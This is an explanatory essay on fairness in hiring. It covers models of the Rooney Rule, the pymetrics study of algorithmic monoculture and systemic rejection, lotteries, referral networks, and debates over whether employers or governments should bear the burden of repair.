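The Rooney Rule reserves one interview for a minority candidate, which is a weaker requirement than an equal shortlist. The US National Football League introduced it for head coaching jobs in the early 2000s, and companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of it. Critics argue that it makes employers interview weaker candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when that is true.

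In their model, minority and majority applicants have the same distribution of potential, and there are $\alpha$ minority applicants for each majority applicant. A biased committee divides every minority applicant's potential by $\beta$ and then picks the finalists who seem best. Potential follows a power law, as scientists' citation counts do, so a few people are far better than the rest. The chance that someone's potential exceeds $t$ is $t^{-(1+\delta)}$, so a smaller $\delta$ makes extremely high potential more common.

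The simplest case has two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority applicant above every minority one. Without the rule, it picks the two best majority applicants. If the best has an expected potential of $z$, the second best has $\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}z$. The best minority applicant has $\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)}z$. Replacing the second-best majority applicant therefore raises the finalists' total potential if

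$$\alpha > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}$$

The best person in a small group is often better than the second best in a large one, so the rule can help even when minority applicants are outnumbered. With $\delta = 1$, it helps if there is more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. When the top applicants are more exceptional ($\delta = 0.5$), about one for every five is enough.

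A less biased committee already picks outstanding minority applicants, so the rule changes its decision only when the best minority applicant looks weaker. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general formula gives the following thresholds for two finalists and $\delta = 1$.

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | Bias ($\beta$) above which the rule raises quality |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
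| 30 | 8.9 |
| 25 or fewer | never |

These biases are severe, since at $\beta = 1.9$ the committee sees only about half of a minority applicant's potential. But the rule has a smaller downside when there are more finalists. With three finalists and equally large groups, the rule produces a gain under the formula at $\beta = 1.5$, where the committee sees two thirds of a minority applicant's potential.

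The model can also be used to estimate a committee's bias from its hiring record over many years. Suppose there are 50 minority applicants for every 100 majority applicants. An unbiased committee would make one offer in three to a minority applicant, but this committee makes only one in ten. With $\delta = 1$, the most likely value of $\beta$ is about 2.1. This assumes that the groups have equal potential. If one of them has had less chance to acquire skills, as in Hu and Chen's model, the estimate of bias will include the effect of that difference, and the Rooney Rule will raise quality in fewer cases.

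### Whether the rule reduces bias over time

Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*, extended this model to repeated hiring. After each round, the panel compares the finalists' actual value with the value it expected and adjusts its view of the minority group. On average, the panel sees a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of a minority candidate's value, where $b$ is fixed and $a$ changes each round:

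$$a_{\text{new}} = a \times \frac{\text{actual value of the finalists}}{\text{expected value of the finalists}}$$

Suppose $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, so the panel sees two thirds of a minority candidate's value. It interviews a majority candidate worth 80 and a minority candidate worth 60, whom it rates at 40. It expected a total of 120 and got 140, so $a$ rises to 4.67 and the fraction it sees rises to 70%. If the panel interviews only majority candidates, it gets what it expected and learns nothing. A screening model that never selects a certain kind of applicant has the same problem.

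Celis and colleagues proved that under the Rooney Rule, how quickly a hiring panel learns to drop its bias depends on the length of the shortlist and the minority's share of applicants, but not on the total number of applicants. Without the rule, learning slows almost in proportion to the number of applicants, because a larger pool contains more majority candidates who look better than the best minority candidate. The panel would still lose its bias eventually, but that could take a very long time.

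They also ran an experiment with 76 people recruited online. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw 100 tiles, half red and half blue, and chose ten. They earned more for choosing tiles with a higher true value, but the blue tiles' displayed values were about two thirds of their true values. After each round, participants learned the true values of the tiles they had picked. About half of the participants had to pick at least one blue tile in each round.

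Over the last 15 rounds, participants under the rule chose 4.0 blue tiles on average, compared with 2.5 for the others. The best strategy would have chosen about five. The rule accounts for one blue tile, which leaves 3.0 against 2.5. Celis and colleagues report that this remaining difference is highly significant, but it is small compared with the variation in people's choices. Participants under the rule achieved 87% of the best possible total and the others 89%, so the extra blue tiles lowered their total by about two percentage points.

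Learning that blue tiles are worth more than they appear is much easier than learning to judge people fairly, because the participants had no prejudice about tiles and saw each tile's exact value at the end of the round. Celis and colleagues say their results don't apply to panels with explicit prejudices, or to panels that interview a minority candidate only to satisfy the rule.

A panel that hires rarely also learns slowly. If the panel in the example above interviewed the same two kinds of candidate once a year, it would take about 19 years to see 90% of minority candidates' value, and by then most of its members would probably have left.

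## Many employers using the same screening vendor

An applicant rejected by one company can apply to another, but the second application is less likely to succeed if both companies screen with the same software. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used products from the hiring vendor HireVue.

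An employer has only its own records, so it can't tell whether the people it rejects are also rejected everywhere else. Bommasani and colleagues solved this by obtaining the records of another vendor, pymetrics. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

### How pymetrics decided whom to recommend

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job and compared these with the results of random people from its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of a position's applicants. The others had little chance, since a position drew 2,404 applications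 on average, too many for a recruiter to read.

A model built this way favors people who resemble the current staff, so a company's past hiring affects whom it considers next. Pymetrics (2023) says it removes bias from every algorithm and keeps checking after release because the applicant pool can affect the results.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes an audit of how the vendor pymetrics tested its models before release. Pymetrics funded the audit. The company tested each model on more than 10,000 people from its database, with equal numbers from each protected group. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8 when either the top half or the top 30% passed, pymetrics retrained or abandoned the model. Wilson and colleagues read the source code and found that it did what the company claimed. They didn't examine how the models treated real applicants.

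### What pooling the results hid

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. New York's audit law allows auditors to pool employers' data in this way.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They had enough data to look for adverse impact against Black applicants in 772 positions, and found it in 82, or 10.62%. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions, and those 47 received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants. They found it against white applicants in only four positions. These counts include a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once. Without it, the count for Black applicants would be 136.

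A small example shows how pooling can hide such a gap.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 410 of 700 (59%) | 0.98 |

Neither job favours Black applicants, so there is no opposite gap to cancel this one, unlike in the earlier pooled audit example with two employers. The pooled rates are nearly equal because Black applicants applied mostly to the warehouse job, where the software recommends more people.

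Averages also hide differences between employers in studies that aren't about software. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports the experiment that Bohren and colleagues drew on, which covered 108 large companies. It found no significant average gap between men and women in how often employers contacted them. But the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and some firms favoured men.

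If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions as often as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to those positions, so the 11,513 additional applications imply an average gap of about 29 percentage points in recommendation rates.

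The test probably flagged these 82 positions partly because they received so many applications, since a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant when more people apply.

Race is known for only 40% of applicants, because many employers didn't let pymetrics ask and some applicants didn't answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, since they couldn't test positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the missing data could skew the 10.62% share in either direction, as in New York's audits.

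The results after release probably differed from the tests before it because the people tested were different. A balanced sample from a database can differ greatly from the people who apply for a particular job in a particular city. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because they didn't see how pymetrics developed its models. They also had no data on job performance, so they can't say whether better hiring justified the gaps or whether a fairer model would have worked as well.

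### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means every employer a person applies to rejects them. In the pymetrics data, it means the person got no recommendation for any position that used pymetrics, though they may have applied elsewhere. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some of these repeated rejections were automatic. Companies shared 42 of the models, so a person who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score twice. But few people did this, and more often different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

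Some people would fail everywhere by bad luck alone, so Bommasani and colleagues compared the results with a baseline of independent decisions. If $s_j$ is the share of applicants that position $j$ selects, the chance of rejection from all of $k$ positions is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - s_j)$$

Suppose three positions have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 60%. If the decisions were independent, 12% of the people who applied to all three would be rejected from all three. If applicants were ranked identically for each position, the bottom 40% would be rejected from all three.

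Pymetrics positions reject about half their applicants on average. If every position rejected exactly half and the decisions were independent, about 6% of people would have no recommendation after four applications, and 0.1% after ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and found that systemic rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce at every number of applications.

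For comparison, they ran the same calculation on Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, where employers used a mixture of methods. They treated applications with the same name and personal details as coming from one person.

| Applications per person | Rejected everywhere, if decisions were independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
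| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The two columns don't differ significantly overall. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralised screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters invented their applicants and made the résumés about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was better. Real applicants differ, and employers that don't share a vendor would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Suppose half of applicants have a 65% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 35% chance. If employers decide independently, 9.7% of people will be rejected by all four employers they apply to, close to the 10% in the pymetrics data.

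That simple example gives 0.7% after ten applications, well below the observed 4%. But 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. People who find a job usually stop applying, so people the software rates poorly are probably overrepresented among those who send ten applications. To isolate the effect of sharing a vendor, researchers would need to assess the same real applicants with several vendors' software and compare the results.

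### How many applications it would take

Some people might fail repeatedly because they apply for unsuitable jobs. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by asking pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or 11%.

Applying to 495 positions is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a narrower search. They gave each person a set of plausible models, made up of the models that had actually scored them and any others that had scored some of the same applicants as those models. They then drew models at random from each person's set, which contained 145 models on average. It took 25 applications for the systemic rejection rate to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

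This simulation gives everyone the same number of applications, so its results aren't skewed by unsuccessful people applying more often. It doesn't remove real differences between applicants, though. The average also doesn't show how the worst-off people fare. Someone recommended by only 52 of the 495 models would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by every one of 25 randomly chosen models.

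Most applicants (84%) used pymetrics for a single application, and just 19 people applied to 20 or more positions. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications than getting a recommendation.

### Whether the same people lose out for years

Hedden and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. Suppose two companies have one vacancy each and both rank three candidates in the order A, B, C. The first hires A, so the second hires B. If the second company preferred C to B, it would hire C instead, but one person would still be without a job. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that hiring could slow down if companies all pursue the same candidates.

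This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it leaves open whether the same people are unemployed each time. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the same person can be rejected every time even when companies rank candidates differently. Suppose two companies each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B gets no job, and still gets none if both companies reverse their rankings the next year. Hedden and Raghavan also expect any good algorithm to take account of new credentials and recent work, so a shared ranking would change over time.

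That expectation doesn't fit pymetrics well. Its models scored applicants only on the games, so an applicant who gained a qualification or a year's experience would keep the same score until the stored results expired.

Having more employers to apply to can narrow the gaps between groups, and shared screening could also weaken this effect. The earlier reconstruction based on Bohren, Hull and Imas's callback figures assumed that employers decide independently. In it, Black applicants' impact ratio for getting a first job rose from 0.5 with one local opening to 0.64 with eight. If the eight employers always agreed, applying to all of them would be no better than applying to one, and the ratio would stay at 0.5. Real employers with unfilled jobs would eventually lower their standards, so the effect would be smaller.

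Bommasani and colleagues didn't observe who got hired or what happened to anyone later. They base their claim that repeated rejection does lasting harm on research about unemployment. They cite Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) and Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2019) as evidence that long unemployment lowers a person's chance of an interview, and Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), who found higher death rates among workers who had lost their jobs. None of these researchers studied people whom screening software had rejected, and losing a job may have different effects from failing to find one. It is plausible that employers' use of a shared vendor damages careers in this way, but nobody has yet followed one group of people through the whole process.

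### Testing each position

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, as US guidelines already recommend for a single employer. Measuring it this way would have revealed the gaps that did not show up in the pooled figures.

The main difficulty is that a low ratio among a few applicants can easily arise by chance. More than half of the 1,746 pymetrics positions had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. An auditor could combine several years of applications for the same job, or similar jobs at one employer, but this could hide differences again. Reporting both the pooled and the separate figures would take little extra work, since the vendor already has the data.

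Testing each position can't detect systemic rejection. A hundred positions could all have an impact ratio of 1.00 and still reject the same people.

### Following applicants across employers

Measuring systemic rejection requires linking one person's applications to different employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. The EEOC already collects workforce data from companies with at least 100 employees, but the reports are anonymous totals that can't be linked. Where privacy rules prevent linking, agencies could look for indirect signs, such as longer job searches in the government's monthly household survey.

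One objection to linking a person's rejections across employers is privacy, since the record could do harm if employers saw it. Another is that discrimination agencies may lack the legal authority to act, because they investigate unequal treatment by race, sex, age and similar characteristics, and the people rejected everywhere may have none of these in common.

Counting vendors isn't a reliable substitute, though it would be simpler, because a market with many vendors could reject nearly the same people as a market with one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if firms had ranked people at random. The share with no interview was only somewhat higher when all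 the models came from one developer. The simulation used one job description for all firms and didn't measure how well applicants suited the job, so some of the agreement between models may reflect real differences in suitability.

Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a single algorithm, because discrimination is easier to find and correct when every outcome depends on one ranking. In the pymetrics study, for example, the researchers could link applications and rescore people only because one company held the data and its models produced the same result each time.

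### Access for researchers

pymetrics shared its data voluntarily. It had 30 days to review a draft and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto the results. The researchers' access ended on December 31, 2025, and the agreement required them to delete the data, so anyone who wants to check their findings needs a new agreement with the company.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider making researchers' access to data compulsory. Their model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which does this for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. A hiring law would need a much lower threshold, since pymetrics screened only 3.4 million people in four years.

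They acknowledge that their findings may make vendors less willing to share data or to ask applicants about race. Compulsory data sharing would address only the first problem, because vendors can't share race data they never collected. A law would also have to specify what vendors must record.

### Choosing among similar candidates by lottery

These measures would reveal systemic rejection but not reduce it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose that employers fill some places by lottery. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have a claim to a good, such as a job they are qualified for, and that fairness requires respecting weaker claims as well as the strongest. Always choosing the slightly better of two almost equal candidates gives the other no chance.

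In their weighted lottery, an employer fills places one at a time. If $c_i$ is the strength of person $i$'s claim, then

$$P(\text{the next place goes to } i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where the sum covers everyone who hasn't yet got a place. A pure lottery of this kind could occasionally choose a candidate with almost no chance of success over an excellent one. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates are certain of a place and the lottery covers only those near the cut-off.

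Suppose four employers rank the same 100 applicants identically and each interviews 20. Without a lottery, the same 20 people get all 80 interviews. Under a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top ten and draws the other ten from the people ranked 11th to 30th. Those 20 people have about a 50% chance at each employer, so about 19 of them get at least one interview. In total, about 29 people get an interview instead of 20. This works only if each employer holds its own draw, because if the vendor held one draw for all four, only 20 people would get interviews.

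Jain and colleagues found that a partial lottery can reduce systemic exclusion with little loss in the quality of those selected. In simulations where candidates' quality followed a bell curve and each decision-maker selected a quarter of them, the lottery lowered the expected quality of those selected by 2%. It reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

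They also tested lotteries on records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland. The task was to select those who would stay out of work for at least a year. In one version, they trained a model 11 times on random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 models selected got a place, and a lottery filled the rest, weighted by how many models had selected each person. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places and lowered accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomising the same number of places near the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%. Nobody has run an equivalent test on hiring data.

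Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when claims are unequal, and suggest that the person with the strongest claim may be the one who should get the job. They also argue that, even on Broome's view, giving someone the job outright can be fairer than a lottery. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

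Jain and colleagues have a better argument for lotteries in hiring. They point out that an employer often doesn't know which candidate has the stronger claim. If retraining a model on slightly different data would reverse the order of two candidates, the original order is weak evidence of who should be hired. A lottery between them sacrifices almost no quality, and it prevents a single model's errors from deciding the outcome at every company. This argument doesn't depend on Broome's theory, but it supports a lottery only where the uncertainty is real.

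An employer may still see little reason to give up even a small amount of accuracy when most of the benefit goes to applicants. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two companies can each do better by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet both would hire better people on average if each kept its own weaker algorithm, because two separate judgements provide more information than one used twice. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a vendor could recover much of that information by combining many algorithms into a single score, though they are unsure whether this is practical. The combined score might rank applicants better, but every employer using it would still get the same ranking.

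A lottery that ignores race and sex passes the paired test and doesn't set different cut-offs for different groups, so it avoids the main legal problem with Hu and Chen's rule. But a partial lottery doesn't help people well below the cut-off. In the example with four employers, the 70 lowest-ranked applicants get no interviews with or without it. If a group is concentrated among them because its members had less access to training or first jobs, randomising the choice among similar candidates will leave most of the gap in place.

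## Interventions outside the hiring decision, and who should bear them

A lottery among similar candidates can't help people who never heard about the job or couldn't afford to train for it. Fairness checks on screening software also leave out how people prepared, which vacancies they heard about and who recommended them.

### How referrals reproduce a workforce

Employers fill many jobs through referrals from current employees. Vecchione and colleagues note that auditors can't readily test these jobs, because there is often no advert for a fictitious applicant to answer. People also tend to know others like themselves (homophily). In *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020) modelled the effects of referral hiring when networks are homophilous.

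In their model, two groups are equally able. Each firm has one worker about to retire, who refers one person from the next generation. The firm learns how good that person is and hires them if they are better than the average stranger. Otherwise, it hires at random from the people still looking for work. A person with a referral therefore gets an extra chance at a job.

Suppose 5,000 people from each of groups A and B want one of 1,000 jobs, and 90% of each group could do the work. The retiring workers are 700 A's and 300 B's, and each refers a random member of their own group. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

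| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one referral | 653 | 291 |
| Hired through a referral | 588 | 262 |
| Hired from the pool | 72 | 78 |
| New workforce | 660 | 340 |

No firm considers group membership. In each group, firms hire 90% of the people with referrals and 1.6% of the people in the pool, so the impact ratio is 1.00 for both routes. An audit of software that screened the pool would find no disparity. But a member of B is about half as likely as a member of A to get a job, because fewer members of B have someone to refer them.

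Bolte and colleagues proved that the group with the early advantage keeps higher employment and better wages in every later generation. Wages differ because firms bid against each other for someone with several referrals. The imbalance also wastes information, because employers learn nothing new from a second referral for the same person, while able people in the other group go unnoticed.

If both groups favour their own members equally, the gap eventually disappears. In the example, it shrinks by about 20% in each round of hiring, and it would shrink faster if jobs were less scarce. With 1,000 people in each group instead of 5,000, B's would hold 416 jobs after one round rather than 340.

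The gap can become permanent if people have to pay for their skills. Members of the group with fewer referrals expect lower wages, so at some training costs only the other group trains. In one of Bolte and colleagues' examples, the groups end up equal when training costs 1% of what a skilled worker produces, but at 7.5% the disadvantaged group never trains and the inequality lasts.

### A one-time change in who is employed

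The same process can carry an improvement forward. Bolte and colleagues proved that a small, one-time increase in the disadvantaged group's employment almost always raises its employment, and total production, in every later period. If firms in the example had once employed 400 B's instead of 300, B's would get 420 jobs in the next round instead of 340. Over all later rounds, the 100 extra jobs would lead to about 400 more.

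Referrals, as well as better recruitment and screening, could explain Miller's finding that the Black share of employees kept rising after firms stopped being federal contractors. Employees usually refer people to their own employer, so referrals could produce this pattern at a single workplace. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require records of how each firm found its new workers.

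Larger changes can backfire for a time. When referrals are spread more evenly, firms assess and reject more people, which leaves more rejected applicants in the pool. This makes hiring from the pool less attractive, so firms accept weaker referrals, most of whom still come from the advantaged group. In one of Bolte and colleagues' examples, this happens when the disadvantaged group's share of jobs passes about 35.5%. By their formulas, its share in the next round then drops only slightly, from about 49% to 48%.

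Bolte and colleagues also suggest that hiring platforms tell employers which applicants have already been rejected after a referral. Employers would then favour applicants who had never been referred, which raises both the disadvantaged group's employment and total production in the model. This works because firms in the model judge referred workers perfectly, but real employers make mistakes, and a visible record of rejection could spread one employer's mistake to all the others.

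### Disrupting a mechanism or using it

McMillon's draft economics paper *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) describes two ways to respond to a process that amplifies inequality. Policymakers can disrupt the process, or they can reduce the inequality directly and let the process amplify the improvement.

In the model, a gap left by an injustice would fade by itself, keeping a fraction $\delta$ of its size in each period. But people's prospects also depend on those of others in their network. If $d$ is the strength of that effect and $x_0$ is the original gap, the expected gap after $t$ periods is

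$$x_t = (\delta + d)^t\,x_0$$

The gap fades if $\delta + d$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Interventions can disrupt the process by lowering $d$, for instance by desegregating referral networks, or exploit it by lowering $x_0$, for instance through temporary affirmative action.

McMillon also applies the distinction to criminal records. A government could persuade employers to care less about records, which would disrupt the link between unjust arrests and hiring, or it could reduce unjust arrests, which would improve employment through the same link.

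In the referral example, the gap shrinks by about 20% each round. In the last of the table's three cases, a fifth of each group's referrals go to the other group from the first round onwards.

| Round | B's jobs, no change | 100 extra jobs for B's, once | A fifth of referrals cross groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| 1 | 340 | 420 | 404 |
| 2 | 372 | 436 | 454 |
| 3 | 397 | 448 | 478 |
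| 5 | 434 | 467 | 495 |

Mixing referrals across groups closes the gap sooner than one-time extra hiring, but the mixing has to continue. The two policies partly substitute for each other, though doing both closes the gap fastest. If a fifth of referrals cross groups, 100 extra jobs lead to only about 90 more in later rounds instead of 400, because the mixing weakens the amplification.

Network effects can also be strong enough to make a gap permanent. McMillon argues that a modest intervention would then fade, whereas one large enough to pass a tipping point would sustain itself. The equation above can't show this, because in it any remaining gap would grow again. The argument depends on a more complicated model with two stable outcomes, which McMillon describes but doesn't develop. McMillon acknowledges that this feedback is hard to measure, because each inequality is both a cause and an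 effect of the others. A government relying on a tipping point would therefore not know where it was.

### Changing who hears about a job

Employers can influence whom their workers refer. Bolte and colleagues cite a recruitment experiment in Malawi by Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018). The researchers asked a firm's applicants to refer other people, and varied whether they could refer anyone or had to refer someone of a particular sex. Men who could refer anyone referred few women, although men could find qualified women when the firm asked for them. Paying for the referred person's performance didn't change this. A firm could therefore reach suitable women in men's networks by making a more specific request.

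Employers can also advertise more widely or recruit in new places, but this can worsen their results on a fairness check. Suppose 200 A's and 100 B's apply for a job, and the software passes 40% of each group. A recruiting campaign then brings in 100 more B's, of whom 15 pass. The number of B's who pass rises from 40 to 55, but B's selection rate falls to 27.5% and the impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.69. An employer worried about the four-fifths rule might cancel a campaign that was working. US guidelines let regulators take special recruiting into account, but an employer can't be sure that they will.

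The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that researchers have studied the cost of outreach far less than the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in models. An employer choosing between better software and more recruiting visits therefore has little evidence to guide the decision. Narayanan also cites research on welfare programmes in which, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than improving the model that selects them. The equivalent in hiring would be to use a cheaper ranking tool and interview more people, but nobody has shown that the result applies to hiring.

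### Where in a pipeline to spend money

Governments and employers could also pay for better preparation. *Pipeline Interventions* (Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models how to divide a fixed budget across stages of life such as school, college and work. People start in different circumstances and have a certain chance of reaching each position at the next stage. A planner can pay to change those chances, and the cost is the total amount of change.

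The gain for a group from one such change is

$$\text{gain} = \text{change in chance} \times \text{share of the group who reach that point} \times \text{difference in prospects}$$

Suppose 40% of group B attend a better school and the rest attend a weaker one. The same budget can either raise group B members' chance of attending the better school by 20 percentage points or raise the chance of getting a job by 20 points for everyone who attended the weaker school.

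| | School matters less | School matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job after the better school | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a job after the weaker school | 20% | 10% |
| B's chance of a job now | 36% | 42% |
| After spending on school places | 44% | 58% |
| After spending on hiring | 48% | 54% |

Neither school spending nor hiring spending is always the better investment. Spending on schools reaches everyone in group B, but its benefit is limited by how much the schools differ. Spending on hiring changes the outcome directly, but only for those who attended the weaker school.

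Arunachaleswaran and colleagues nevertheless doubt that acting only at the last stage is enough. Their example is the shortage of women among computer science professors, which has causes going back through graduate school to childhood. They also note that interventions often cost more the later they come, though their example does not account for this.

The best plan also depends on its goal. Suppose there are four groups, one of which contains 97% of people, and nobody has any chance of a good job. The budget can raise one group's chance to 100% or all four groups' chances to 25%. Helping only the largest group gives the highest average chance, 97%, but leaves the other three groups with none. Helping all four is best for the worst-off group, but the average is only 25%. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that choosing the best plan for the worst-off group can lower the average by a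 factor about as large as the number of groups.

The lower average comes from assuming that it costs as much to change the chances of a small group as those of a large one. If a programme instead costs the same for each child, the budget that gives 97% of people a good job could give every group a 97% chance without lowering the average.

Their model also assumes that a person's prospects depend only on their current position, so two graduates of the same school have the same chances, wherever they grew up. If employers discriminate or rely on referrals, a place at a better school is worth less to members of B than the model suggests.

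### Who owes what

One position is that an employer owes applicants equal treatment, while unequal preparation is a matter for schools and public policy. An employer that judges everyone by relevant skills did not decide which schools they attended. If it lowers its bar for one group, the burden falls on the firm and the applicants who miss out. A government can intervene earlier and spread the cost through taxes, and voters can remove it if they disagree. Chetty and colleagues found that moving to a better neighbourhood helps children more the younger they are when they move, which supports intervening early. Even Hu and Chen, who propose a hiring rule, allow that other interventions could reach the same steady state.

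Hiring through referrals is a problem for this position. A school can teach someone the skills for a job but can't make a company's staff recommend them. An employer that fills its vacancies through referrals also treats outsiders unequally, since they never get a chance to apply. So an employer that takes equal treatment seriously should at least advertise its jobs openly.

The opposing view is that employers share the duty because hiring helps cause unequal preparation. Hu and Chen describe people's investments in skills as "choices rather than givens" that depend partly on the chance of being hired. An employer that benefits from a pool of trained applicants therefore can't claim that the pool's composition has nothing to do with employers. People also become qualified for more work by working. Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence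 in hiring and organizational inequalities*, point out that someone who is never hired has no chance to perform or win promotion, and they call for a "chain of responsibility" across the many parties involved.

Vendors belong in that chain because of what they know. Only pymetrics, for example, held the records that revealed systemic rejection.

A single firm has almost no effect on people's decision to train, as defenders of equal treatment can point out, but that is a reason for a rule that binds all employers, or for public funding, more than a reason to do nothing. Coate and Loury's bonus for workers and Komiyama and Noda's hiring subsidy both use public money to change what happens in the labour market. Who should act is therefore a separate question from who should pay, and the two sides disagree less about who should act than they may appear to.

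Narayanan thinks both sides are looking too narrowly if they argue about the model, because fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes decisions, including its goals, staff, appeals process and the society around it. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness in hiring "a bandage for a bandage" because employers adopt the software to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose people, and the audits then fix the software.

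As evidence, Narayanan says that vendors publicise their bias audits but, to his knowledge, have never allowed an independent test of whether their tools predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when the journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the video. A tool like that could give every group the same scores and still be useless. Employers also use such tests mostly for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on poorer people. A fairness measure that covers only one tool can't detect this unequal burden.

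Narayanan goes too far in saying that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with real outcomes. Testing the pymetrics positions one by one showed in which jobs Black applicants were losing recommendations, a useful starting point for investigation. Narayanan accepts fairness metrics as diagnostic tools but objects to treating them as targets. Studying the whole institution would produce better evidence about what works, but it wouldn't determine who should bear the burden. Narayanan leaves that to democratic politics and argues that advocates of fairness have neglected the work of changing public opinion.

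### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several parts of this dispute are factual, and better data could narrow the disagreements over how much of the skills gap comes from hiring, whether a one-time change in employment lasts, and whether a given sum does more good in schools or in workplaces. Whether bias audits delay deeper reform is also a factual question, though Narayanan thinks it is hard to test.

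Other parts are value judgements, which no experiment can settle. They include whether an employer that unintentionally contributes to a disadvantage has a duty to repair it, whether some applicants may lose out to close a gap they didn't create, whether to raise the average or help the worst-off, and who has the authority to decide.

Who should be responsible depends on facts as well as values. If hiring had no effect on how people prepare for jobs, the main argument for a shared duty would fail, and employers would be responsible only for their own selection and recruiting. If hiring caused half of the gap, a defender of equal treatment could still argue that the government should pay for the repair, but not that schools alone should carry it out.
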